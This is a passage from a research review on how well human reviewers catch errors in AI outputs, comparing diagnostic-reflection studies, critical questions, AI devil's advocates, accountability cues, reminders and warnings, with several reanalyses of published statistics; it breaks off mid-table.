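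Later experiments weaken the case for focusing on specific findings. In *Think Twice* (Mamede, Hautz and colleagues, 2020), doctors returned to difficult cases and reflected on their first diagnoses. Their accuracy rose regardless of which kind of evidence they looked for. Going back to the case may therefore matter more than listing a particular kind of evidence.

Sibbald, Sherbino and colleagues (2019), in *Debiasing versus knowledge retrieval checklists to reduce diagnostic error in ECG interpretation*, gave 40 first-year residents and 21 cardiology fellows either a checklist about biases or one meant to help them recall relevant medical knowledge. Neither checklist reduced errors overall, though both may have helped the residents. The bias checklist did not reduce errors even in cases designed to induce a bias. With 61 participants, the study could have missed a small benefit, but it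 does not support the idea that a knowledge checklist is reliably better than a bias checklist.

### How large is the average effect?

*Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting* (2022) provides the most relevant pooled estimate, combining 29 studies with 2,732 participants. The average improvement was 0.20 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.29) after excluding three studies that trained people with the tool first. In the dermatology trial, one standard deviation was about 13 percentage points, so an effect of 0.20 would be a little under 3 points there. The trial's actual gain was 11 points, about four times as large.

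The researchers call the average effect small but clinically important. They found no significant differences between subgroups, so the pooled data don't show that one type of tool works better or that one type of user benefits more. Prakash, Sladek and Schuwirth (2019), in *Interventions to improve diagnostic decision making*, estimated a larger effect of 0.38 (0.23 to 0.52) for guided reflection alone. However, their search ended in 2016, before the null results from Lambe and Sibbald.

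Evidence from real practice is scarce. *Two decades of diagnostic safety research*, an overview from October 2025, notes that studies of doctors' reasoning are still mainly experiments and simulations. One exception is a study by John Ely and Mark Graber, who had proposed diagnostic checklists with Croskerry in *Checklists to Reduce Diagnostic Errors*. They tried a checklist with primary care physicians seeing patients, and AHRQ's table records no significant difference.

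### Bias or missing knowledge?

Geoffrey Norman, a co-author of the Sherbino and Sibbald studies, has long disputed the assumption behind these tools. *Dual process models of clinical reasoning*, by Norman, Pelaccia and colleagues, argues that diagnostic skill depends mainly on knowledge. On this view, most errors happen because the doctor doesn't know enough about the disease, and a question can't supply that knowledge. For example, a student who has never learned what a lung abscess looks like on an x-ray will call it pneumonia no matter how many times they are asked what else it could be.

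This would explain why debiasing mnemonics do so little. It also fits experiments by Norman, Sherbino and others in which telling doctors to take their time didn't improve accuracy, and wrong diagnoses took longer than right ones. Mamede and Schmidt reply that the doctors in these experiments spent only about 20 seconds longer on each case, too little to count as careful reflection. Wrong diagnoses may also take longer because the cases are harder.

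The opposite view is still common in teaching. In *Cognitive Errors and Debiasing*, a lecture for new emergency doctors, Ginsburg (2025) attributes medical errors largely to faulty thinking rather than lack of knowledge.

One experiment gives a rough idea of how both could be true. In *Exposure to Media Information About a Disease Can Cause Doctors to Misdiagnose*, 38 residents read a Wikipedia article about one of two diseases. Six hours later, they diagnosed cases that superficially resembled one disease or the other. They scored 0.56 out of 1 on cases that resembled the disease they had read about and 0.70 on the others. Missing knowledge can't easily explain the 0.14 gap, because reading an article doesn't reduce what a doctor knows. But the residents also fell 0.30 short of a perfect score on the other cases. The article therefore accounted for about a third of the shortfall on the biased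 cases (0.14 out of 0.44), even though the researchers had designed the cases to mislead.

According to Mamede and Schmidt, reflection brought accuracy back to the level of the unbiased cases. It seems to have helped the residents use what they already knew, and to have left most of their other errors uncorrected. The two sides disagree less on this point than their arguments suggest, because Mamede and Schmidt accept that reflection can only draw on existing knowledge. They also report that students gained nothing from it on cases far beyond their ability.

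### What carries over to reviewing AI outputs

In nearly all these experiments, doctors made the first diagnosis themselves. Reviewers start with the AI's answer, so a prompt could help them more. Doctors must look for a mistake using the same knowledge that led them to it, whereas a reviewer may know something the AI missed. O'Sullivan and Schofield noticed that their interviewees rarely changed their minds once they had answered, but reviewers may be less attached to an answer they didn't produce.

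But a reviewer who starts from the AI's answer may never form an independent view of the case. *Diagnostic Errors Induced by a Wrong a Priori Diagnosis* (Meyer, Filipovic and colleagues, 2021) resembles AI review more than the reflection trials do. It randomly assigned medical students to be told the right diagnosis, a wrong one (a blood clot in the lung) or none before they assessed a simulated patient having a heart attack. This tests the harm from a wrong suggestion, but it can't show whether a prompt reduces that harm, because the groups did not differ in whether they had one.

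Error rates also differ between these studies and AI review. Researchers choose difficult cases, so participants often get half or more of them wrong and have many errors to correct on a second look. With an AI that is usually right, the same prompt could introduce more errors than it corrects. Most of the medical studies report net accuracy, which doesn't show how many right answers participants abandoned.

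A lack of knowledge will probably limit people who review AI outputs too, as it did with the rule-based errors in the emissions figures. Access to the evidence probably matters too. If the simulator result also applies to these reviewers, someone who reads only an AI's summary of a patient's record will gain little from reflecting on it.

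## Do questions about how the AI could be wrong help its reviewers?

Some questions about an AI's output probably help reviewers more than others, but there is little evidence that any of them works better than asking none. In the most direct comparison, people who considered the assumptions behind an AI's plan missed fewer errors than people who imagined one of its steps failing. Neither group clearly did better than people who got no extra question.

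### How the questions differ

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) compared two questions about the plans that some AI systems show before they write a draft. For the first, people picked a step and were given possible answers to tick for a question such as "What assumptions underlie plan step 5?" For the second, they chose the most critical step in the plan and wrote what would happen "if this step fails or changes".

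A third question, "Why might this be wrong?", is the closest to the older instruction to consider the opposite. In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) had a language model raise objections to an AI that predicted reoffending, with questions such as "Is the RiskComp model biased against Black defendants?" Ghosh and colleagues describe the meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues as a test of asking why the AI might be wrong. This seems mistaken, because the forcing designs in that experiment changed only the timing of the AI's suggestion.

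Other questions are about the evidence. In *Engaging with AI*, Chen, Luo and Sra (2025) showed people AI-written questions about how the food in a meal affects blood sugar. In *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023) turned an AI's explanations into questions. For example, instead of saying that an argument is weak because it relies on a single case, a system could ask whether a single case is enough to support the conclusion.

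### Five writing tasks and three faulty plans

Ghosh and colleagues recruited 214 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each person reviewed an AI's plan and draft for five writing tasks, three of which had an error planted in the plan:

| Task | Error in the plan |
|---|---|
| Notice about library services (a warm-up) | None |
| Report on users' reviews of an app | One step stressed the positive reviews, although many were negative |
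| Essay in favour of importing prescription drugs | None |
| Summary of a council meeting for the mayor | No step covered follow-up actions, which the task asked for |
| Summary of new findings about Anne Frank's death | Two steps added themes the task did not call for |

The drafts followed the plans, so they had the same faults. GPT-4o had written everything in advance, and all participants saw the same text.

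After reading the plan and draft, people rated how close these were to being ready to use. Next, 45 people answered the assumptions question, 50 answered the what-if question, 59 answered both and 60 only clicked "Proceed". Everyone then rated the output again and wrote feedback on it. The researchers counted over-reliance when someone accepted a faulty output without noticing the planted error, and under-reliance when someone rejected a sound one.

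Over-reliance was lowest in the assumptions group and highest in the what-if group. The difference was statistically significant (effect size Cramér's V = 0.19, on a scale from 0 to 1). This is a gap of about 19 percentage points if the two groups missed around half the errors, and about 15 points if they missed 80%. The assumptions group was also more accurate than the what-if group across all five tasks (V = 0.12).

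No group differed significantly from the group without a question in over-reliance, under-reliance or accuracy, but the questions may still have had an effect. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in over-reliance between the assumptions group and the group without a question would extend about 11 points either side of the estimate, even if every judgement were independent. The true uncertainty is larger because each person judged three faulty outputs, and the simple tests treated those judgements as unrelated.

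The comparison group also had more prompting than most reviewers get. Everyone rated the output twice and then had to say what would improve it, with a possible bonus for good feedback. Asking what would improve the output also asks what is wrong with it, so the experiment measured the value of adding another question of that kind.

Answering both questions didn't clearly help. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that the second question may have divided people's attention too much. But the group with both questions didn't differ significantly from the assumptions group either, so the apparent difference between those two groups may be due to chance.

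The scoring may also have misclassified some good reviews. The essay that counted as error-free includes the name of a data file, which an executive audience would find odd. The council summary describes the vote as unanimous, but the transcript shows only that the motion carried. A reviewer who caught this problem but didn't notice that the follow-up actions were missing could still have counted as over-reliant.

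### A model that seems to contradict the result

Ghosh and colleagues also fitted a statistical model of accuracy that accounted for the task, participants' traits and repeated judgements by the same person. The odds ratio for the assumptions group compared with no question was 0.45. According to the paper's appendix, the outcome was coded as 1 for a correct judgement and 0 otherwise. If so, the assumptions question more than halved the odds of a correct judgement, which is the opposite of the paper's main conclusion.

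The most likely explanation is that the model actually used 1 for an incorrect judgement. The table shows the model's published estimates and what they would mean if the coding were reversed.

| Question | Rank for accuracy in the raw data | Model's estimate, labelled as accuracy | Accuracy if 1 meant incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | 1 | 33% | 67% |
| Both | 2 | 42% | 58% |
| None | 3 | 52% | 48% |
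| What-if | 4 | 58% | 42% |

The model's order of the groups is exactly the reverse of the raw order, and its results for the tasks are reversed too. In the raw data, people were less accurate on the three tasks with planted errors, but in the model they appear more accurate on those tasks. Adjusting for participants' traits could shift the groups' results a little, but it is very unlikely to reverse both rankings. The appendix also interprets the low figure for the assumptions group as a lower chance of judging the output incorrectly, which makes sense only with the reversed coding.

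With the coding reversed, the odds of a correct judgement were 1 / 0.45 = 2.2 times as high with the assumptions question as with no question (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 3.7). The practical difference is smaller than the model's percentages suggest. They put the assumptions group 25 percentage points ahead of the what-if group, but a V of 0.12 means the raw gap was at most about 12 points.

The p-values are also inconsistent. In the model, the comparison between the assumptions question and no question had p = .002 before correction for multiple comparisons. The appendix reports p = .33 for the same comparison after Tukey's correction, a standard adjustment for comparing every pair of groups. With four groups, that correction should raise .002 to only about .01, so one of the figures may belong to a different pair.

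So the experiment supports the assumptions question over the what-if question, since both analyses show this once the coding is reversed. It doesn't establish that the assumptions question is better than no question. The simple tests showed no significant difference between those two, and the model that may have shown one was reported with errors that only the original data could resolve.

The results on personality also make more sense with the coding reversed. People who scored higher on actively open-minded thinking, which measures willingness to consider evidence against one's own views, would then be more accurate rather than less. Need for cognition would have a slight negative association with accuracy, though this could be chance, so the results don't support the idea that people who enjoy thinking do best with these questions.

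### Did the assumptions question give away the answer?

The two questions differed in more than the kind of thinking they required. GPT-4o wrote a separate set of possible assumptions for each step of each plan, and some of them came close to naming the error. In the council task, one option for the last step was "Action-items are not the focus of executive awareness." Anyone who remembered that the mayor wanted action items could see the problem at once. In the task about app reviews, the options for the faulty step contrasted highlighting positives with presenting a balanced view.

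The what-if question used the same template every time and contained no such hints. It was also badly suited to two of the three errors. People had to choose the most critical step from those in the plan, so they couldn't choose one that was missing. In the Anne Frank task, the faulty steps were the unnecessary ones, and looking for the most critical step would tend to lead people away from them.

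People who got the assumptions question didn't necessarily see the hints. They had to answer the question for only one step, although on average they chose to answer it for several. In a plan with six steps and one fault, someone who picked steps at random would reach the faulty one a sixth of the time after one question and half the time after three.

If the hints caused the difference, the result is still useful, but it has less to do with assumptions. It would suggest that reviewers catch more errors when given a specific claim to agree or disagree with. An organisation would then need a way to write good options for every output without knowing where the errors are. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that writing good prompts is difficult and that this could affect how well the prompts work.

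The unequal group sizes are a smaller concern. Ghosh and colleagues assigned people to the four groups in turn and attribute the differences to dropout. The assumptions group ended up a quarter smaller than the group without a question, so it may have lost more of its less patient members. But the group that answered both questions kept 59 people, so the assumptions question probably didn't make many people drop out.

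### Which question did people prefer?

Participants rated the combination of both questions as significantly more helpful than either question alone, but their ratings of the two single questions did not differ significantly. The data therefore don't clearly support the claim in the paper's abstract that participants found the what-if question more helpful, even though it did less for their performance.

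In separate interviews, 12 people tried both questions and a version with no question. Six liked the assumptions question best and four preferred the what-if question. When asked which best helped them review the output critically, seven chose the assumptions question and five chose the what-if question. Three people named the assumptions question as the least useful, while only one named the what-if question.

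The group that answered both questions shows the clearest mismatch between opinion and performance. They found the questions most helpful but did not detectably benefit from them. In a weaker example, the what-if group made the most errors but still gave their question ratings similar to those for the assumptions question, which suggests that people can't easily tell whether a question has helped them.

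The questions didn't make the tasks feel noticeably harder. Overall mental workload was similar in all four groups, though people found the assumptions question less demanding than the two questions together.

### A devil's advocate against the AI

A devil's advocate argues against a view so that others will test it. Chiang and colleagues gave this role to GPT-3.5 in an experiment with 350 people in 120 groups, most of them groups of three. Each group predicted whether eight criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Members first answered alone and then saw a prediction from an AI called RiskComp. They discussed the case in a text chat before giving their final answers, and the majority answer became the group's prediction.

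The researchers deliberately excluded Black defendants with relatively few previous offences from RiskComp's training data. RiskComp was right on 37.5% of the test cases involving such defendants and 62.5% of the others, or about 56% overall.

Some groups had no devil's advocate. The others had one that opposed either RiskComp's prediction or the view most members held at first. It either posted three short criticisms at the start or joined in throughout, replying whenever someone argued for the position it opposed.

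Only the version that argued against RiskComp throughout the discussion significantly improved accuracy, by 0.135 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.002 to 0.269). For a decision that is either right or wrong, one standard deviation is at most about 50 percentage points, so the gain was at most about 7 points, or roughly half an extra correct decision in every eight. This could easily be a chance result, because the p-value was .047 and four versions were compared with the control group.

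None of the versions significantly reduced how often groups followed RiskComp's wrong predictions. The version that posted criticisms of RiskComp at the start seemed to make groups follow more of its correct predictions, though this could be due to chance (p = .062). Arguing against a correct answer may lead people to find good reasons for it.

Some of the objections were sensible, but participants couldn't check them. One was about whether RiskComp took account of the severity and context of a battery charge, but the defendant's profile didn't describe the context. When the devil's advocate kept bringing up information that nobody had, participants made fun of it or got frustrated. It also sometimes repeated the same argument, and some participants then decided to ignore it.

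The successful version also made the discussions less pleasant. Groups that had it wrote about 200 more words than groups without a devil's advocate. Their members rated their own performance lowest on average of any condition, although their decisions were the most accurate. They also rated their teammates' information as less useful than the control group did (3.8 versus 4.4 out of 5).

A devil's advocate that always opposes the AI becomes less useful as the AI improves. RiskComp was right in slightly more than half the cases, so the devil's advocate argued for the wrong answer in those cases. If the AI were right 90% of the time, the devil's advocate would argue for the wrong answer 90% of the time. Reviewers would probably either learn to ignore it or start rejecting good outputs.

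### Questions about the evidence

Chen and colleagues asked 108 people which of two meals was better for someone with type 2 diabetes. For each of 20 pairs, people answered alone, then saw the AI's choice and could change their answer. They then got one of six kinds of support, such as an explanation, the AI's confidence or AI-written questions, and could change their answer again. Only 18 people got each kind of support.

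In the first two steps, people switched away from 94 of the 203 correct answers they had given alone when the AI was wrong. When the AI was right, they corrected 200 of their 481 wrong answers but also abandoned 62 correct ones. Overall accuracy rose from about 65% to 68%, although the AI alone would have scored 77.5%.

The questions that followed did not detectably improve accuracy (p = .302). A group of 18 could reveal only a large effect, so a smaller benefit is still possible. The paper's other claims about the questions conflict, which makes them hard to use. According to one passage, the questions helped people follow the AI when it was right and not when it was wrong, but according to another, they made people worse at this. The questions also significantly lowered trust in the AI according to the text, but the same drop is attributed in a table to a chart of past performance.

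Two participants' comments are more informative. They had noticed the AI referring to pizza when there was none on the plate, and one said this made them want to choose the other meal. The software generated its questions from a description of the meals, so a mistake in the description could carry over into a question. Someone who reads a question about pizza can see from the photograph that something is wrong. The question can therefore expose an error even if the person never answers it.

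This also shows the risk of letting an AI write questions about its own work. A question about pizza reveals the mistake because the photograph plainly contradicts it. If the AI had misjudged something that people can't see, such as the sugar in a sauce, the question might have repeated the error and made it seem more credible.

### Turning explanations into questions

Danry and colleagues found that people judged logic more accurately when an AI framed its explanations as questions than when it explained the causes of its judgement. This is encouraging, but such questions still reveal what the AI treated as relevant. In the example about an argument that relies on a single case, the question already points to the weakness, so the person only has to confirm it. A reviewer can't count on this kind of help when the AI hasn't detected its own error.

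A related approach is to leave out part of an explanation so that people have to work it out. De Jong and colleagues (2025) found that these partial explanations reduced over-reliance but helped less than full explanations did. Making people do some of the reasoning is therefore not always an advantage, especially if it means withholding information that would help them spot an error.

### Why a specific question might work better

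A question about a specific part of an output shows the reviewer where to look, which should make checking easier. A general question such as "Could this be wrong?" leaves the reviewer to decide what to check, and the easiest answer is that the output looks fine.

Research on language models is consistent with this. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) reports that warning people about AI as a source of information lowered their general trust in AI but did not reduce the influence of specific false content on their reasoning. People can apparently accept that an AI makes mistakes without recognising a specific mistake when they see it.

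The same paper summarises *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026), in which 77 people solved quizzes, summarised articles and planned trips with a language model that gave them plausible but false information. Those who relied on the model least took care to understand the task and went through the material in detail. Those who relied on it most tended to skip understanding the task and copy whole paragraphs. Some of them hesitated over false information but accepted it anyway. A question that sends people to a particular passage might encourage the more careful approach, but the careful participants may simply have been more knowledgeable or more motivated.

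The interviews by Ghosh and colleagues offer a little more support. Seven of the 12 participants looked at the source material only after the AI had produced its plan and draft. The assumptions and what-if questions both often prompted people to return to that material. But if returning to the source were enough, the what-if question should have done better in the main experiment.

The advantage of specific questions is still an inference, because none of these experiments changed only how specific the question was. The assumptions question in the writing experiment was more specific than the what-if question, but it also offered answers to tick, contained hints and could cover several steps. A fairer test would ask everyone the same question, such as "What supports this?", about either the whole output or one marked sentence. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) proposes a reflective interface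 for people who write with AI, which would suit this test.

Specific questions could also do harm by drawing attention away from everything they don't cover. If a form always includes a question about the figures in a summary, reviewers may check the figures carefully and skim the rest. They could then miss more errors overall, even while catching more of the errors in the figures.

### One faulty summary and five questions

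An invented example shows how much the wording could matter. A supplier sends an office this email:

> From 1 June, paper will cost £21 a box instead of £18. Orders placed by 15 May and delivered before 1 June will still cost £18.

An AI summarises it for the person who orders supplies:

> The price of paper rises from £18 to £21 a box on 1 June. Orders placed by 15 May will still cost £18.

The summary leaves out the delivery condition. If the office orders 200 boxes on 14 May for delivery in July, it will expect a bill for £3,600 but receive one for £4,200. A reviewer sees the email and the summary side by side, with one of the questions below. The answers are guesses about what a reasonably careful person might write.

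| Question | A likely answer | Would it lead to the error? |
|---|---|---|
| Why might this summary be wrong? | The AI could have misread a price or a date | Probably not, because every price and date matches the email |
| What would happen if the most important part were wrong? | We might pay £3 a box too much | Only if the possible cost makes the reviewer reread the email |
| What does the second sentence assume? | That only the order date matters | Probably, if the reviewer then checks this against the email |
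| Does every order placed by 15 May cost £18? | No, it also has to arrive before 1 June | Yes, but someone must already have doubted that sentence |
| Which words in the email say who still pays £18? | "placed by 15 May and delivered before 1 June" | Very likely, because the reviewer has to find the condition to answer |

The first question could even do harm. A reviewer who thinks of misread figures, checks all four and finds them correct will probably approve the summary with more confidence than before.

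The assumptions question works only if the reviewer thinks of the right assumption. A reviewer could validly answer "That we buy paper from this supplier" and still miss the problem. Offering "The delivery date doesn't matter" as an option to tick would help a great deal, but whoever wrote that option would already have found the problem.

An organisation could ask the last question about every price or deadline in a summary, whether or not anyone suspects an error. A reviewer who finds that the words match has a good reason to accept the sentence. A question that presumes a fault could encourage reviewers to reject correct outputs, and this one might limit that. Asking it about every sentence of a long report would take too long, so someone would have to decide which statements are important enough to ask about.

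It would also miss anything the summary left out. Suppose the email had ended by saying that the supplier no longer accepts orders of fewer than ten boxes, and the summary didn't mention this. The reviewer could trace every sentence of the summary to the email and still not notice the omission. To catch it, the question has to start from the email, for example by asking what the email requires the office to do and whether the summary includes all of it.

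## Do accountability cues, warnings and reminders to check help?

Telling people that an AI system makes mistakes has reduced over-reliance in some experiments, and teaching them about automation bias seems to help too. Plain reminders to check have made no detectable difference, and in one hiring experiment, telling people they were responsible for the decision did not make them check more. Accountability cues reduced errors among students working with automated aids but not among professional pilots. Financial penalties helped only partly, as people who stood to lose money for every wrong answer still did much worse with bad AI advice than people who had no AI.

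Some of these measures could make checking seem more worthwhile, though none shows reviewers what to look for. A warning makes an error seem more likely, and accountability and financial incentives make missing one worse for the reviewer, but a reminder to check does neither.

### What accountability research predicts

Expecting to explain a decision to someone is slightly different from being responsible for it. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, describes responsibility as an obligation and accountability as "a preparedness to account". For example, a clerk can be responsible for invoices for years without anyone asking how they checked one.

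Much of the theory comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock. Wilkins summarises several of Tetlock's experiments from the 1980s, in which people who expected to justify their judgements processed evidence more thoroughly and gave less weight to what they learned first. The second result is relevant to reviewers who see an AI's answer before anything else. But the participants were judging other people, not a machine's output.

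*Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews research on when accountability reduces bias, has no effect or makes bias worse. It argues that accountability improves thinking mainly when people learn, before they decide, that they will have to justify how they reached their decision to an audience whose views they don't know.

The timing matters because people who have already decided tend to defend their decision. If a clerk approves an invoice and then learns that a manager wants reasons, the easiest course is to justify the approval. The audience's views matter because people who know what the audience wants to hear can simply say it, while people who don't know have to prepare for objections from any side, which means looking for weak points in their own reasoning.

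Wilkins points out that people at work usually know their audience's views. For example, when an employer has just bought an AI system to speed up its invoices, its staff can be fairly sure that it wants them processed quickly.

### How accountability can produce agreement

In *Making raters more accountable for their performance ratings* (1993), some students expected to justify performance ratings to one of their professors. The paper summarises Tetlock's findings that people think more carefully when they don't know the view of the person they must answer to, but shift their decision towards that view when they know it. Those who know it may also rationalise an earlier decision more often.

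Professionals can respond in the same way. In *Do the Right Thing*, staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability could lead them to emphasise whatever was acceptable to the people they felt accountable to, rather than the most accurate information.

A reviewer might agree with an AI defensively even without wanting to please anyone. Suppose that the reviewer thinks an output has a probability *p* of being wrong, and wants only to avoid blame. Overriding the AI is then the safer choice if

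*p* × (blame for accepting a wrong output) > (1 − *p*) × (blame for rejecting a right one)

If approving a wrong output and rejecting a right one attract equal blame, a reviewer who wants to minimize blame should override the AI whenever its output is more than 50% likely to be wrong. But a reviewer who wrongly follows the AI can point to it as an excuse, which isn't possible after a wrong override. If rejecting a right output attracts three times as much blame, the threshold rises to 75%, and the reviewer will approve an invoice total that is 60% likely to be wrong. Reminding the reviewer that someone will ask about the decision may double the blame for both mistakes, which would leave the threshold at 75%.

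### Answering for the process or the result

An employer can hold a clerk accountable for the result ("Did we pay the right amount?") or for the process ("How did you check the total?"). Results seem to be what matters, but they say little about how carefully someone works with a good AI. If the AI reads 95% of invoices correctly, a clerk who approves everything unread will still be right on 95%. An audit of 20 invoices chosen at random would find no mistakes with a probability of

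0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

So the clerk would get a perfect score in more than a third of such audits. If the auditor asked how the clerk had checked each total, the lack of checking would be harder to hide.

*Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, a chapter about how managers evaluate employees, reviews psychological experiments that emphasise the benefits of holding people accountable for their process, and points out blind spots in that research. One risk is that people learn to produce evidence of a process instead of following it. A clerk can tick a box marked "checked against the scan" without looking at the scan. This is harder to do if the form requires the clerk to enter the words or figures on the scan that support the total.

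Accountability also affects some professions more than others. INFORMS's *Accountability Keeps Decisions More Honest – Sometimes – Says Study of Two Professions* (2000) describes research by Russo, Meloy and others in which professionals making a decision distorted new information to favour whichever option was currently ahead. This matters for AI review because an AI's suggestion may be ahead from the start if the reviewer sees it first. Accountability reduced the distortion among salespeople, but only to a limited extent, and not among auditors.

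Hall (2015) reviews research that links accountability to wasted resources, flawed performance evaluations and more stereotyping by age. Lerner and Tetlock (2003) propose a framework in which several factors together determine whether accountability improves a decision. On this view, whether accountability works depends on who is accountable to whom, and for what.

### Students with automated aids

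Early tests with automation were encouraging. In *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996) reported that people in a simulated cockpit were significantly less prone to automation bias if they saw themselves as accountable for their accuracy or performance. In an experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), students made fewer errors if they were accountable for either their accuracy or their overall performance. According to Wilkins, accountability reduced both omission and commission errors.

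The effect on omission errors is notable because these errors occur when no alert prompts the reviewer to check. Avoiding them takes steady attention to everything the aid might miss, and people who expect to account for their whole performance have a reason to sustain it. However, Wilkins notes that in the earlier experiments the researcher acted as an authority figure and was present throughout. An employee who reviews outputs alone may not feel the same pressure.

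*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* (Shah and Bliss, 2017) tested 52 students on a simulated combat task in which an aid helped them identify targets. The aid was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among students who were held accountable.

The difference could have disappeared because accountability led students to catch the worse aid's mistakes. It would also disappear if accountable students ignored the aid altogether, but then those with the better aid would lose its benefit. The result is uncertain either way, because each of the four groups had about 13 students, assuming they were equal in size.

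Wilkins tested whether accountability works without an authority figure in the room. Forty people played a computer game with an automated partner. Half expected an interview afterwards, and the other half were told that nobody was collecting data. The groups differed significantly in how many resources they shared and in both the player's and the partner's scores. They did not differ significantly in how ready they felt to justify their decisions or in any of six measures of workload.

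The experiment is weak evidence about reviewing, because it did not measure whether people followed wrong advice. The difference between the groups could also come from the control group's instructions rather than the expected interview, because people who think that nobody is recording anything may make less effort than they would in an ordinary job. Wilkins calls the results inconclusive.

### Pilots who felt accountable

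Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested professional pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits in simulated flights that included opportunities for omission and commission errors. Unlike with the students, varying how accountable the pilots were had no significant effect on performance. But pilots who said they had felt accountable for their performance double-checked the automation more.

The correlation between feeling accountable and checking more doesn't show that the feeling makes pilots check more, because the researchers did not assign the feeling at random. Conscientious pilots may both feel more accountable and check more, without either causing the other.

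An invented example shows how large a gap this could produce. Suppose that half of all pilots are careful by habit. Among careful pilots, 80% say they feel accountable and 80% double-check. Among the others, 30% say they feel accountable and 30% double-check. Within each group, pilots who feel accountable are no more likely to check than those who don't. Yet in the two groups combined,

- of those who feel accountable, (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3) / (0.8 + 0.3) = 66% double-check;
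- of those who don't, (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.3) / (0.2 + 0.7) = 41% double-check.

The gap is 25 percentage points, even though feeling accountable has no effect in this example. Checking carefully could also have led pilots to describe themselves as accountable when asked. The researchers found the link in analyses they ran after the main comparison had failed, when a chance pattern is more likely to attract attention.

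The same caution applies to Skitka's first flight experiment, in which students who felt that the aid relieved them of responsibility followed more of its wrong instructions (a correlation of 0.66).

Accountability may have had no effect on pilots because they already answer to their airline and to regulators, and a researcher could add little to that. The result therefore doesn't prove that accountability is useless to professionals. Existing oversight might also explain why accountability did not help the auditors. If so, accountability cues would most help reviewers who currently answer to nobody.

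### Telling people that they are responsible

Many organisations use a simpler cue, such as a box that reads "I take responsibility for this decision" or an honesty statement to sign before starting. Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues tested a message about responsibility in a hiring experiment (*Check the box!*, 2023). Participants chose between job applicants with help from an AI system that displayed its analysis on a dashboard. Before starting, some read only general information about the system. Others also read that it could make errors, or that they were responsible for the decision.

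Only the message about errors made people check more, although the researchers had expected both messages to do so. People told that they were responsible did not check more than those who got the general information.

The participants may have already assumed that the decision was theirs, in which case the message told them nothing new. It also gave them no reason to doubt the system, and people can be responsible for a decision without having to explain it to anyone. The result is not a strong test of accountability in Lerner and Tetlock's sense, but it is evidence against relying on a sentence telling people they are responsible.

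The error message increased checking and made people think they had decided better. According to the paper's abstract, people who checked more also chose more suitable applicants, but this is a correlation, like the one among the pilots. The abstract does not report that the message itself improved choices, although it recommends such messages for that purpose.

### The word "Verify"

Skitka tested a one-word reminder with 144 students, 48 working alone and the rest in 48 pairs. Each of these 96 crews flew four simulated flights with an automated aid that failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. For half the crews, the word "Verify" appeared with every instruction from the aid.

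The crews also got one of three kinds of training. In the normal version, they learned that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and map, and in the second, that they had to. The third explained that people tend to rely too much on automated aids, described omission and commission errors and how to prevent both, and told crews to verify every instruction.

The "Verify" reminder had no significant effect on either kind of error. It appeared with both right and wrong instructions, so it did not indicate which ones to doubt. It could not be expected to prevent omission errors, because it appeared only when the aid gave an instruction. An experiment of this size could still have missed a modest benefit. If the two halves of the sample had made the same number of commission errors, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would extend about 0.8 errors in either direction,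 compared with an average of 3.25 errors.

Only the training made a difference:

| Training | Wrong instructions followed (of 6) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| "You can verify" | 3.84 | 1.61 |
| "You must verify" | 3.31 | 2.12 |
| Explanation of both kinds of error | 2.59 | 1.72 |

Crews who learned about the errors followed 43% of the wrong instructions, compared with 64% after the normal training. Their omission errors did not detectably fall, even though they had been told in training to watch the gauges when the aid was silent.

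The statistics behind this result seem to contain a mistake. Skitka reports an *F* of 12.80 for the effect of training, which would be very strong evidence. *F* is the variation between groups divided by the variation within them. If each kind of training had 32 crews, the figures in the table give

*F* = 12.6 / 3.35 ≈ 3.8

The printed value is close to the numerator of this fraction, so the report may have given the numerator instead of the ratio. An *F* of 3.8 is still statistically significant, with a p-value of about .03. The difference of 1.25 errors between the explanation and the normal training also remains significant, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.4 to 2.1.

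But the report also says that the explanation did significantly better than telling crews they must verify. By the same calculation, that difference of 0.72 errors could easily be due to chance, so the data don't show that explaining the errors works better than firmly telling people to check. The two might even have similar effects, since crews told they must verify also averaged fewer errors than crews told they can verify, though not significantly.

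Skitka does not report whether the explanation made crews reject or delay more of the aid's correct instructions. Some of the gain could have come from crews becoming more suspicious of all instructions.

Adding a second person did not help either. Pairs made about as many errors as students working alone, although both members were supposed to monitor the flight. The 75 multiplication problems that the co-pilots also had to work through may have taken much of their attention, or each person may have left the checking to the other. Skitka cites earlier research in which people made more than twice as many errors spotting brief flashes on a screen in groups of three as they did alone. Adding a second reviewer may therefore weaken the sense of accountability unless each reviewer has to answer for something specific.

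### Warnings that the AI makes mistakes

*Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) provides the strongest evidence for warnings. In three preregistered experiments, people classified images of invented tissue samples. Each sample contained dark and light cells, and the more common colour showed whether the patient had a fictitious disease. A simulated AI labelled 60 samples and got ten wrong, all of the same kind, with a 60–40 split between the colours. None of the errors came in the first ten samples, so people saw the AI give correct labels before it made a mistake. They then classified 25 more samples without the AI.

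In the first experiment, 175 students were in three groups: one read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, one read that 80% were correct, and one read nothing about its accuracy. In the second, 198 people recruited online read that AI systems can help reduce human error, and half also read that such systems "are not infallible" and can be biased. The message appeared once, at the start.

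The table shows how often people misclassified the kind of sample that the AI got wrong. The figures for the second experiment are averages over two versions of the task.

| What people read | Errors with the AI | Errors after the AI was gone |
|---|---|---|
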